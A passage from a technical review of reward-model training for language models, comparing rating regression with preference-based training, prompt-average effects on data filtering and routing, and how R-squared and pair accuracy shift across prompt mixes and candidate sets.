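For a more realistic test, they collected 1,000 prompts from seven datasets and generated 1,000 responses to each with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They represented each response by 3,072 numbers from inside that model and took labels from three existing reward models, each in a separate run. They trained linear scorers with both methods on the same responses to 800 prompts, then used the scorers to choose among the 1,000 responses to each of the other 200.

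With 64 or more labelled responses per training prompt, value-difference regression had significantly lower regret under all three label models. At 512 responses, it reduced regret by 9.7 and 13.0 percent with two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 and by 24.0 percent with ArmoRM. ArmoRM is itself a hybrid of regression and comparison training. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), its developers first trained it to predict attribute ratings by regression, then used a Bradley–Terry loss to train a layer that combines the predicted ratings.

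This experiment supports training on differences when labels are plentiful, but 512 labels for each of 800 prompts is about 410,000, twenty times as many as HelpSteer2 has. Human datasets usually have two to four responses per prompt, far fewer than the 64 at which the advantage became consistent. The scorers were also linear, with fixed features. A large network that adjusts its own features may predict prompt averages better and lose less by fitting them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't isolate why differences helped.

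Their test on competition mathematics, in which reward models guided a search for solutions, adds little evidence. With a linear scorer, training on preferences led to 16 correct answers out of 100, and value regression led to 15. With a small neural network, the figures were 13 and 10. Each figure came from a single run of the search, so differences of one and three problems could easily be chance.

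### The matched comparison on HelpSteer2

A fair test on human data needs the same prompts and responses with both kinds of label. In 2024, Wang and colleagues made this possible by adding direct comparisons to HelpSteer2. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct either to predict helpfulness ratings or to fit the comparisons, and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 response pairs. Overall accuracy on RewardBench is the average over four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

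The comparison included three pairwise losses. Plain Bradley–Terry training uses only which response won. A margin loss, like the one used with UltraFeedback, uses the strength of the preference, rated from 1 to 3, as the margin. A scaled loss multiplies each pair's loss by that strength, so that clear preferences count more.

| Training method | From the base model | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
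| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% | |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Regression and the best pairwise loss differ by 0.3 points. An accuracy near 93 percent measured on fewer than 3,000 pairs has a standard error of about half a point, so the two are effectively tied. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters less than whether training uses all the information in them. Differences within individual categories are larger. Regression scored about four points higher than plain Bradley–Terry training on both difficult chat and safety, but two points lower on reasoning.

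Starting Bradley–Terry training from the finished regression model gave accuracy 1.0 to 1.5 points higher than training without that starting point, depending on the loss. Only the model trained with the scaled loss exceeded the regression model's 93.0 percent. Extrapolating the change in its weights beyond the end of training raised its accuracy to 94.1 percent. The combined models learned from both ratings and preferences, so part of their advantage may come from having more labels.

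HelpSteer2 was also a favourable dataset for pointwise regression. Almost none of the variance in its ratings lies between prompts, so the model had little prompt variation to fit alongside the differences between responses. The near tie is therefore weak evidence about datasets where a large share of the rating variance lies between prompts.

Preferences that annotators gave directly were better training data than preferences inferred from ratings. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry models trained on converted ratings did comparatively poorly. They attribute this partly to pairs that had equal ratings but differed in quality.

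### Later comparisons

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) repeated both kinds of training on these data with 40 smaller models, from 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, mainly to learn which base model to start from. Replacing the usual Llama 3 model with the best alternative of similar size improved RewardBench results by 3 to 14 percent, while the 2024 gap between regression and plain Bradley–Terry training was less than 2 percent. The two kinds of training weren't matched closely enough to show which is better. Regression used two passes over about 20,000 rated responses, while Bradley–Terry training used one pass over fewer than 7,000 pairs. The researchers also chose the weights for combining the regression model's attribute scores by accuracy on held-out human preferences, so the regression results depended partly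 on comparisons. Their Bradley–Terry training used only the plain loss, which had done worse than the scaled one in the 2024 test.

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network with two outputs, one on preference pairs and the other on HelpSteer2's attribute ratings. They selected responses by best-of-n and evaluated the selections with a larger reward model. The joint network did better than a Bradley–Terry model alone or the average of two separately trained models. That average did worse than the Bradley–Terry model alone because the separate regression model was weak.

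The preference output of the joint network performed about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute outputs. Training on ratings seems to have improved the internal features that both outputs share, so it could improve rankings even though the final score came from the preference output. The judge in this experiment was another reward model, not a person.

### Is the right order enough?

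Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the same order as the true rewards, without recovering the rewards themselves, because choosing among responses depends only on their order. They call this order consistency. The Bradley–Terry model is one way to achieve it, even if its probabilities are inaccurate.

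Their simpler alternative is to mark every response that won its comparison as 1 and every response that lost as 0, train an ordinary classifier to predict the mark from a single response, and use its log-odds as the score. This is pointwise training, but it avoids the problem with prompt averages. When each prompt contributes one winner and one loser, every prompt's average mark is one half, so the marks have no between-prompt variance.

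Sun and colleagues prove that a model which agrees closely enough with noisy annotators also orders most pairs correctly by true reward. If the model agrees with at least 1 − δε of annotations, it orders at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of pairs correctly, where κ is the probability that a pair is too close for annotators to judge reliably. This guarantee is weak at realistic noise levels. With δ and ε both at 0.1, the model must agree with at least 99 percent of annotations, and the guaranteed accuracy is still less than 50 percent.

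Their experiments are more informative. In more than 12,000 runs with six language models, they used existing reward models as simulated annotators and tested each trained model by having it choose the best of 500 responses. The classifiers usually did better than the Bradley–Terry models, and their performance fell less as annotation errors increased. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

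Sun and colleagues also compared responses to different prompts, which recovers some of the information that same-prompt pairs leave out. With 40,000 comparisons, this produced better selections than same-prompt pairs did. The gain depended on how much the responses to one prompt differed. When they paired the two middle responses out of ten, training on same-prompt pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt comparisons helped a lot. When they paired the best response with the worst, the advantage mostly disappeared. This resembles the rare-contrast case in Lee and colleagues' simulation. However, the simulated annotators who made the cross-prompt comparisons had scores on a common scale, and a person asked whether a recipe is better than a history essay may not have one.

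### Learning how strong a preference is

Even if only the order matters, the strength of a preference can help a model learn that order. If people strongly prefer A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, then B is probably better than C, even though nobody compared B with C. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea without requiring numerical ratings.

Their method starts from comparisons with some indirect sign of strength, such as how quickly an annotator decided. It groups comparisons within which the sign should mean the same, for instance those by one annotator, and ranks each group from strongest to weakest. It then trains the reward model so that stronger preferences get larger score differences. For two comparisons whose preferred responses lead by Δ₁ and Δ₂, with the stronger one first, the model maximises

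exp(Δ₁) / (exp(Δ₁) + exp(Δ₂) + 1) × exp(Δ₂) / (exp(Δ₂) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with no difference, which the method always ranks last. This pushes both leads above zero. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry probability. The method doesn't assume that the steps on the strength scale are equal, so it makes weaker assumptions about the annotations than regression does.

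In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry models trained on all the data while using 61 to 83 percent of it. Regression on the response times did worse than ignoring them, because the simulated annotators worked at different speeds and the regression did not adjust for this.

Kaufmann and colleagues then repeated the training over 30 random splits of MultiPref, a dataset with 5,323 prompts and four human annotations per comparison. They measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench. Ranking comparisons by how many annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points over plain Bradley–Terry training, and matched the accuracy of plain training with about 30 percent fewer pairs. Ranking them by whether annotators called their preference slight or clear raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.41). Using response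 times worked poorly, perhaps because annotators spent much of the recorded time on other questions.

A label is more likely to be correct when four annotators agree, so the improvement from agreement may come partly from relying less on doubtful labels. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned distances between responses. The HelpSteer2 results fit this explanation. Giving clear preferences more weight improved plain Bradley–Terry training by 1.2 points, but using preference strength as a required distance between scores didn't improve it.

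### When ratings help and when they hurt

Ratings are the only option when each prompt has one response. Training on them also improves rankings when responses to the same prompt seldom differ in the features that matter, as long as the model can predict how ratings differ between prompts or there are few such differences. It is more likely to make rankings worse when the model can't predict these differences and they account for much of the variance. Differences in leniency between raters have a similar effect if one person rates all the responses to a prompt, because that person's leniency shifts all those ratings by the same amount.

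A developer who doesn't know which case applies can use held-out data to decide. In their simulation, Lee and colleagues trained on a weighted mixture of the pointwise and difference losses. They used five-fold cross-validation, keeping all responses to a prompt in the same fold, and chose the weight with the lowest difference loss on the held-out prompts. This is equivalent to choosing the highest within-prompt R-squared. Choosing by total R-squared would have rewarded models for fitting the prompt term.

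The chosen mixture's regret was close to the better method's in every setting with δ above 0. The procedure failed at δ = 0 because held-out pairs can't test a feature that never differs within a prompt.

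## When does a reward model need more than the right order within each prompt?

Choosing a reward model by within-prompt R-squared makes sense if the model will only compare responses to the same prompt. That criterion can be wrong for a developer who wants to keep the best 30 percent of a dataset, because that requires comparing responses to different prompts.

### Four responses to two prompts

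Suppose a pool has two responses to each of two prompts, and a developer keeps the two responses with the highest scores.

| Prompt | Response | Human rating | Model D | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | b | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | c | 2 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | d | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| | **Kept** | | a, b | c, d | a, b |
| | **Average rating of kept** | | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
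| | **Pair accuracy** | | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Model D reproduces the ratings. Model E adds 5 to both scores under the second prompt. Pair accuracy stays at 100 percent, but the developer keeps the two worst responses. If the model added 2.5 instead, the developer would keep a and c, whose ratings average 3. Model F ranks both pairs in the wrong order, but the developer still keeps the best two responses. Total R-squared is 1 for Model D, −9 for Model E and 0.2 for Model F, so in this example it indicates the quality of the selection better than pair accuracy does.

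The same constant affects any rule that accepts all responses above one threshold, and any comparison between language models that answered different prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave five language models different mixes of prompts, the models' ranking by average score differed from their ranking on all prompts in up to 12 of 20 trials, depending on the reward model.

### How Poolwise measures a selection

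Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's Poolwise protocol starts with a pool of N responses, each with a score and an independent quality label. It keeps a fixed share of the pool, normally the 30 percent with the highest scores, and reports the average label of the kept responses and, separately, within-prompt pair accuracy. The tie-breaking rule must not use the labels. Confidence intervals come from a cluster bootstrap that repeats the selection in every bootstrap sample.

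Two reference points help interpret the result. Random selection gives the average label of the whole pool, and sorting by the labels themselves gives the highest average possible. That maximum is too high a target for a reward model, because sorting by noisy labels also selects responses whose raters happened to be generous.

When two sets of scores select different responses, the change in quality is

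change = share of the kept set replaced × (average label of responses entering − average label of responses leaving)

The main test pool has 378 prompts from HelpSteer's validation data, each with four rated responses. Keeping 30 percent means keeping 454 of the 1,512 responses.

### Training with the wrong prompt averages

The pointwise loss has one part for errors in the differences between responses and another for errors in the prompt averages. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of the same model that differ only in the second part:

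- **Correct averages:** the average score under each prompt should match that prompt's average rating.
- **Permuted averages:** the average score should match the average rating of some other prompt, assigned at random.
- **Omitted averages:** the loss has no second part.

The permuted version is a control. Its targets have the same spread as the correct ones, so it would also show any benefit that came only from anchoring the scores to a common scale.

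Qwen3 language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were fine-tuned on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four responses each, using five random seeds for each version. Then 30 percent of the responses to 1,123 other prompts were selected. Random selection would give an average helpfulness of 2.85, and perfect sorting would give 3.81.

| Prompt averages in training | Selected helpfulness, 1.7B | Pair accuracy, 1.7B | Selected helpfulness, 0.6B | Pair accuracy, 0.6B |
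|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| Permuted | 3.234 | 74.7% | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| Omitted | 3.226 | 76.1% | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At 1.7 billion parameters, the average helpfulness of the selected responses was 0.118 points higher for the model with correct averages than for the model without averages (interval 0.072 to 0.160), although its pair accuracy was 0.8 percentage points lower. This gain equals one extra rating point for every eight or nine responses kept. Measured the same way as recovery, the model with correct averages achieved 52 percent and the model without averages 39 percent. Correct averages also led to better selection with every seed at both model sizes.

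All three versions used the same training settings, which were chosen earlier for ordinary pointwise regression. The two controls might have done somewhat better with settings chosen for them.

A second experiment trained the models on HelpSteer2's preference pairs and tested them on the 378 HelpSteer prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with correct averages selected responses rated 0.078 points higher than with permuted averages, 0.060 points higher than with omitted averages and 0.180 points higher than with Bradley–Terry training. The averages can help even though almost none of the variance in HelpSteer2's ratings lies between prompts. That near-zero share means only that one response's rating doesn't help to predict the other's. The average of the two ratings still shows whether the pair is good or bad, and a loss based on differences discards that information.

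In this experiment, the model with correct averages also had the highest pair accuracy of the three versions (68.1 percent, against 66.4 and 65.0), so better ranking within prompts could explain part of its advantage, but probably not most of its advantage over the model with permuted averages. When the models were used to pick the best of four responses to each prompt, the difference between those two was only 0.021 points, which could be due to chance.

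### Subtracting prompt averages from released models

Developers can remove prompt-level information from an existing reward model's scores without retraining the model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two small language models write twelve reference responses to each prompt, scored them, and subtracted each prompt's average reference score from the scores of the responses to that prompt in the pool. This leaves the order within every prompt unchanged.

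The table lists the six released reward models tested, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first three were trained on preferences and the last three on ratings.

| Reward model | Share of kept set replaced | Rating of responses entering | Rating of responses leaving | Change in selected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
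| Tulu-3 | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
| URM | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
| DPA-Mistral | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

Every model selected worse responses after the subtraction. For the first Skywork model, the helpfulness of selected responses fell from 3.27 to 2.94. Random selection would give 2.83, so the model lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance. The subtraction made the models keep fewer responses from prompts with good responses and more from prompts with bad ones. Between 29 and 102 fewer of the 454 kept responses came from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses.

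Subtraction also lowered the quality of the selected responses at every share kept, from 10 to 70 percent. On 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, the share of selected responses that followed all instructions fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. For 500 news articles, the selected summaries covered less of the important content with five of the six models, though chance could explain the drop for one of those five. When two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, were used as judges, subtraction lowered the helpfulness of the responses they selected by 0.10 and 0.22 points, respectively.

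The losses were larger on average for the three models trained on preferences, at 0.25 points compared with 0.11 for the others, even though such training doesn't constrain the constant added to all of a prompt's scores. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) speculate about two reasons why these constants aren't arbitrary in practice. Preference datasets usually contain many prompts with few responses each, so a single scale for all prompts may be the easiest thing for a language model fine-tuned on them to learn. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt.

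The size of the loss depends on the reference responses. With six references from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.26 points, and the smallest loss could be due to chance. A reference average combines the reward model's own constant with the real quality of the reference responses, so the experiment can't separate the two. Giving the reference average a fitted weight, instead of subtracting it in full, changed the helpfulness of the selected responses by only −0.01 to +0.02 points compared with raw scores.

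Subtracting each prompt's average score does less harm when prompts don't differ much in the quality of their responses. On HelpSteer2's validation data, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the average score of the two rated responses to each prompt. The rank correlation between scores and ratings over all responses rose slightly for four of the six models, while a similar subtraction on HelpSteer lowered it for all six. The helpfulness of the selected responses still fell on HelpSteer2, by 0.01 to 0.24 points. With two responses per prompt, each score becomes plus or minus half the difference between the original scores, so two excellent responses both end up with scores near zero.

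### A high between-prompt share can be wrong

If prompt-level information helps with selection, one might expect the best reward model for it to have a high between-prompt share of variance. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured this share as an intraclass correlation on both datasets.

| Source of scores | HelpSteer validation | HelpSteer2 validation |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.26 | −0.01 |
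| Six released reward models | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Reward model scores vary far more between prompts than human ratings do. Rater noise explains some of the difference on HelpSteer. Correcting for it raises the between-prompt share of variance in human ratings to 0.32–0.55, depending on the reliability estimate taken from HelpSteer2. Noise can't explain the difference on HelpSteer2, where that share is close to zero before correction.

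The share only measures how much scores differ between prompts. Adding a random constant to all the scores under each prompt would raise the share but make the selection worse. When the correlation over all prompts is split into within-prompt and between-prompt parts, the share determines the weight of the between-prompt part, and r_B, the correlation between prompt averages, measures how accurate that part is. Applying an increasing function to all scores can also change the share without changing which responses the developer keeps.

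The models trained on HelpSteer2 pairs are a real example. At 1.7 billion parameters, the Bradley–Terry model had a share of 0.71 on HelpSteer, and the pointwise regression model had a share of 0.45. The Bradley–Terry model's selection had an average rating of 3.04, compared with 3.22 for the regression model's selection.

Comparing each prompt's average score with its average rating gives more direct evidence, but the two averages should come from different responses. Otherwise, a model that only scores good individual responses higher will also appear to predict which prompts have good responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore averaged the scores over one half of each prompt's responses and the ratings over the other. On HelpSteer, the reward models' correlations were 0.22 to 0.31, compared with 0.38 between the average human ratings of the two halves. On HelpSteer2, the models'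 correlations were within 0.08 of zero. Their scores on HelpSteer2 still differ a lot between prompts, but these differences don't predict how people will rate another response to the same prompt.

Replacing every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", still left a substantial between-prompt share of the variation for every model. Much of that share must therefore come from features that responses to the same prompt have in common, such as their subject or format. On HelpSteer, however, the correlation between average scores and average ratings fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15, so the useful part of the prompt-level information seems to depend on having the actual prompt as input.

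A developer who wants to filter data can test the selection itself on labelled responses instead of relying on these indirect measures. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose among nine scorers this way rather than by pair accuracy, the helpfulness of the selected responses on held-out prompts rose by 0.04 points. The gain came entirely from one half of the data, where the two rules chose different scorers. It disappeared without the 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating. Those prompts can't contribute to pair accuracy, but the filter still ranks their responses against responses to other prompts.

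### Does better filtering produce a better language model?

The evidence so far concerns ratings of the selected responses and comes from a few small pools. The HelpSteer labels are also noisy because each response had only one rater. Random noise can't explain why correct averages beat permuted ones, but it makes the absolute figures less certain.

A higher average rating also may not make better training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that selecting across prompts changes the mix of prompts in the data. A filter that correctly prefers good responses will tend to keep easy prompts, but a language model may learn more from a decent answer to a hard prompt than from another excellent answer to an easy one.

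One preliminary test of this final step compared two training sets built from the same pool, one using raw scores and the other using scores with the reference average subtracted. The sets shared only 30 percent of their combined contents. A small language model was trained on each set by direct preference optimization. Both trained models won 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the untrained model, and neither of two judges clearly preferred one trained model to the other.

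Filtering may still make a difference despite this result. Training on either set barely changed the judged quality, so there was little improvement for a better filter to increase. The judges were also unreliable. When the experimenters swapped the order of the two responses, one judge kept its verdict on 22 to 27 percent of prompts and the other on 8 to 12 percent, so both chose mostly by position.

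### Removing offsets when training a language model

Prompt averages help with filtering, but there is a good case for subtracting them in reinforcement learning. Policy gradient methods sample a response and multiply its score by the direction that would make the response more probable. Adding a constant to all scores under a prompt changes how much individual updates vary. It doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1 and can't all rise together.

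Suppose a language model gives two responses with equal probability, and a single parameter makes the first more likely and the second less likely. The directions are +0.5 and −0.5, and each update is the sampled response's score times its direction. With scores of 1 and 0, the update is 0.5 if the model samples the first response and 0 if it samples the second, for an average of 0.25. If both scores are 10 points higher, the updates are 5.5 and −5. The average is still 0.25, but a single update is now a poor estimate of it. Subtracting the average score makes the scores 0.5 and −0.5, and the update is 0.25 whichever response the model samples.

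Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a similar correction to help stop reward models from relying on shortcuts. Their method learns an offset for the prompt template during RLHF and subtracts it before updating the language model. This is consistent with the filtering results, because the average score under a prompt can be correct and useful for comparing prompts, yet still add noise to an update that depends only on comparisons within a prompt. A developer can keep the raw scores for filtering and subtract the averages for training.

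### Learning one scale from users' reactions

Another way to get scores that are comparable across prompts is to train on labels that describe each response by itself. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) derives such labels from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and language models. A language model classified the user's next message after each response as a rejection of the response, a correction of an error, engaged follow-up, explicit satisfaction or none of these. Dropping the last group left 186,000 responses with labels from 1 to 4.

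Their reward model learns by ordinal regression. For each response it estimates the probabilities that the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is

score = 1 + P(label > 1) + P(label > 2) + P(label > 3)

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 would give a score of 2.6. Training doesn't require equal steps between labels, since each threshold has its own probability, but the final score makes the steps equal by giving each probability the same weight.

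Peng and colleagues tested whether scores are comparable across prompts by computing the area under the ROC curve on 948 held-out responses with positive or negative feedback. This area is pair accuracy over all prompts instead of within one, so it measures how often a positive response scores higher than a negative one, even when they answer different prompts. WildReward did significantly better than several reward models trained on preference pairs.

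That comparison favours WildReward for reasons besides its training method. The test labels came from the same conversations and nearly the same procedure as its training labels, so it had learned this procedure's criteria for satisfaction. WildReward's advantage disappeared on the HelpSteer test, which used different labels. Its selection had an average rating of 3.24, within the other six reward models' range of 3.20 to 3.33, and that average fell by 0.17 points when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the reference averages.

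Users' reactions can also contain prompt-level biases. People often complain when a language model correctly refuses a harmful request, which makes refusals look like bad responses. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels, about 0.3 percent of the data. Their smaller model preferred the proper refusal in 90 percent of test pairs with the correction and 29 percent without it.

### Predicting the score before there is a response

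A service with several language models may choose which one should answer a prompt before generating any responses. Hasanaliyev and colleagues predict each language model's expected reward for the prompt, meaning the average score over all the responses it might give. For each of 4,000 prompts, they sampled 32 responses from each of five language models, averaged each model's scores, and fitted a linear formula to predict these averages from a numerical representation of the prompt.

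On held-out prompts, the predictions had an R-squared of 0.46 to 0.59 for one reward model, 0.29 to 0.45 for a second and 0.22 to 0.44 for a third. All three were trained on preference pairs, so their training didn't guarantee that prompt averages would be predictable. Part of the fit comes from differences between categories of prompts. Within mathematics, R-squared was often below 0.2 and in one case −0.21.

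Prompts' average scores can be predictable and still be a poor measure of quality. On HelpSteer2, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a similar formula explained 7 to 31 percent of the variance in these averages, although the averages had almost no relation to people's ratings of other responses to the same prompts.

Routing doesn't need correct prompt averages, however. The router sends each prompt to the language model with the highest

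predicted expected reward − λ × cost

where λ sets how much the operator cares about cost. A constant that the reward model adds to every response to a prompt raises all the expected rewards equally and leaves the choice unchanged. With linear formulas fitted to the same prompts with the same settings, the constant cancels exactly in the predictions too, because the difference between two fits equals a fit to the difference. An R-squared for expected reward is therefore weak evidence about routing, which depends on predicting the differences between language models.

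Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested these differences directly. Their predictions identified which of two language models would give the higher-scoring response about as well as classifiers trained separately for each pair of models. The router also balanced score and cost better than always using one language model or choosing at random. It usually matched or beat a rule that sent each prompt to the best language model for its known category.

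Expected reward can be misleading if a language model's responses vary a lot, since a few excellent ones can raise the average of a mostly poor set. For rewards whose spread around the average is limited in the way a normal distribution with standard deviation σ would limit it, the paper proves that

P(the model with the higher expected reward gives the better response) ≥ 1 − exp(−g² / (4σ²))

where g is the gap in expected reward. At a gap of 2σ, this guarantees only 63 percent, while normally distributed rewards would give 92 percent. Below a gap of about 1.7σ, the guarantee is no better than a coin toss.

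The main routing test used the reward model for both the training targets and the final evaluation, so it can't show that people would prefer the routed responses. A second test on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, replaced the reward model with a check for correct answers. The router performed nearly as well as the rule that was given each question's category.

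## What happens to the two measures when prompts or candidate responses change?

Developers measure R-squared and pair accuracy on one set of prompts and responses, then use the reward model on another. Researchers call a difference between the two sets a distribution shift, and its effect depends on what changes. More variety between prompts can raise total R-squared without improving the ranking of responses to any prompt. Both measures fall when the candidate responses are closer in quality. A change in the offset or scale of the scores can sharply lower R-squared without changing the order of the responses. If the qualities that make a response good change, both measures can fall sharply, and the order can even reverse. Selecting responses for high scores, or training a model to produce them, also causes a shift, but it is a separate problem because it favors responses that the reward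 model overrates.

### A new mix of prompts

Suppose a reward model has a between-prompt R-squared of 0.9 and a within-prompt R-squared of 0.2. If half the variance in ratings lies between prompts, its total R-squared is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If a new mix of prompts raises the between-prompt share to 90 percent, the total becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. Within-prompt R-squared is still 0.2, so the arcsine formula still gives a pair accuracy of at least 65 percent.

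This calculation keeps between-prompt R-squared fixed, but a wider spread of prompt averages would probably raise it too. If the between-prompt and within-prompt variances both start at 1, with error variances of 0.1 and 0.8 respectively, total R-squared is 0.55. If the between-prompt variance then grows to 9 and the errors stay the same size, total R-squared rises to 1 − 0.9/10, or 0.91.

The intraclass correlation of the ratings differs widely between real datasets. It is about 0.02 in HelpSteer2 and roughly 0.75 in Landesberg's main test. With many responses per prompt, a model with an R-squared of 0.9 between prompts and 0.2 within prompts would have a total R-squared of 0.21 on HelpSteer2 and 0.73 on Landesberg's test.

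Merging two test sets can have the same effect. Suppose ratings average 3 for answers to factual questions and 1 for creative writing, and the model predicts both averages correctly. Within each set, the ratings have a variance of 1, all of it among responses to the same prompt, and the model's errors have a variance of 0.8, so R-squared is 0.2. When the sets are merged in equal parts, the difference between the averages adds 1 to the variance of the ratings, but the variance of the errors stays at 0.8, so R-squared rises to 1 − 0.8/2 = 0.6.

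Unlike explained variance, pair accuracy on a mixture always lies between the accuracies on its parts. It can still change with the mix if the model ranks some kinds of response better than others. Landesberg's judge correctly ordered 63.7 percent of untied pairs when the responses were short and 72.8 percent when they were long. Its accuracy would be 64.6 percent if 90 percent of the untied pairs were short, and 71.9 percent if 90 percent were long.

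A developer who knows the new mix of prompts in advance can predict both measures from old test data. The new pair accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each type of prompt, weighted by the expected number of untied pairs for that type. To predict R-squared, the developer has to reweight the squared errors and the squared deviations separately, taking the deviations from the new overall average. Averaging the R-squared values for each type isn't enough.

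### Closer candidates

In best-of-n, one language model usually writes all the candidates, so they may differ less in quality than the responses in a benchmark. Suppose each score equals the rating plus independent noise with a variance of 1, and both ratings and noise are normally distributed. The table shows how both measures change as the ratings of responses to one prompt move closer together. The last column shows how many rating points higher the top-scoring of four responses is expected to be than a random one.

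| Variance of ratings | R-squared | Squared correlation | Pair accuracy | Gain from best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 85% | 1.84 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | −3.00 | 0.20 | 65% | 0.23 |

The reward model is equally good in every row, with a mean squared error of 1. R-squared falls because it divides the same error by a smaller variance. Pair accuracy falls because more of the pairs have similar ratings. In all three rows, the model has a 76 percent chance of correctly ordering two responses rated exactly one point apart.

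Most of the fall in R-squared comes from its penalty for a wrong scale, which grows from 0.05 in the first row to 3.2 in the last. In the last row, noise makes up four fifths of the variance in scores and spreads them more than twice as widely as the ratings. Shrinking each score's distance from the average to a fifth of its size would raise R-squared in that row from −3 to 0.2. This rescaling would not change the order of the scores, so it could not restore the pair accuracy of 85 percent.

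Psychologists know the effect on the correlation as range restriction. An admission test may correlate only weakly with later grades among the students a university accepts, because the applicants with low scores aren't there. If u is the new standard deviation of the ratings divided by the old one, then

new r = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

This holds if the average score at each rating still follows the same straight line and the scatter around that line stays the same size. If the squared correlation starts at 0.8 and the standard deviation of the ratings shrinks to a quarter of its original value, the squared correlation falls to 0.2, as in the table.

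Noise in the ratings has a similar effect. If the noise with a variance of 1 came from the raters instead of the model, and the first column gave the variance of true quality, a perfect model would have the same squared correlations and pair accuracies. The highest accuracy that any model could reach therefore also falls when candidates are closer in quality, so a drop from 85 to 65 percent may not be due to a weakness in the reward model.

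Landesberg's measurements agree with this account. When a judge compared two responses directly, its accuracy rose steadily from 66.3 percent for pairs with the smallest differences in the reference labels to 94.1 percent for pairs with the largest.

### Adding easy candidates

Landesberg also widened the range by adding the deliberately unhelpful system's response to each prompt's four candidates in the main test.

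| Candidates | Correlation over all responses | Accuracy on untied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar responses | 0.47 | 67.6% | 21.0% |
| With the unhelpful response | 0.82 | 88.2% | 67.2% |

The judge and its scores were the same in both rows. It correctly ordered 98.2 percent of the untied pairs that included an unhelpful response, but it was no better than before at choosing among the other four responses. With more easy pairs in the test, the correlation could reach 0.89 and accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points, but the judge again did not improve at ranking similar candidates.

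Dropping ties gave the easy pairs more weight in the overall accuracy. Five responses make ten pairs per prompt, and only the four that include the unhelpful response are easy. But accuracy was 98.2 percent on easy pairs, 67.6 percent on similar pairs and 88.2 percent overall, so about two thirds of the untied pairs must be easy. The judge's many ties can explain this, because they left only about two of the six similar pairs per prompt and nearly all of the four easy ones.

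Recovery rises because a random choice now sometimes selects the unhelpful response. Take the earlier example of four responses with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and add one of 0.10. The average quality of a random choice falls from about 0.74 to 0.61. A judge that rejects the bad response and picks at random among the rest averages 0.74, which is a recovery of 45 percent, compared with zero among the original four.

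The test measured correlation rather than R-squared, but it shows that an easy test set can inflate pair accuracy. Predicting how a judge will choose among similar candidates requires testing it on similar candidates, as Landesberg recommends.

### A new offset or scale

In the first row of the table on closer candidates, the ratings have a variance of 4, the errors have a variance of 1, and R-squared is 0.75. If the model adds 2 points to every score on a new set of prompts, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 5, and R-squared falls to 1 − 5/4, or −0.25. If instead every score's distance from the average doubles, the mean squared error is 8 and R-squared is −1. In both cases, pair accuracy stays at 85 percent and the squared correlation at 0.8.

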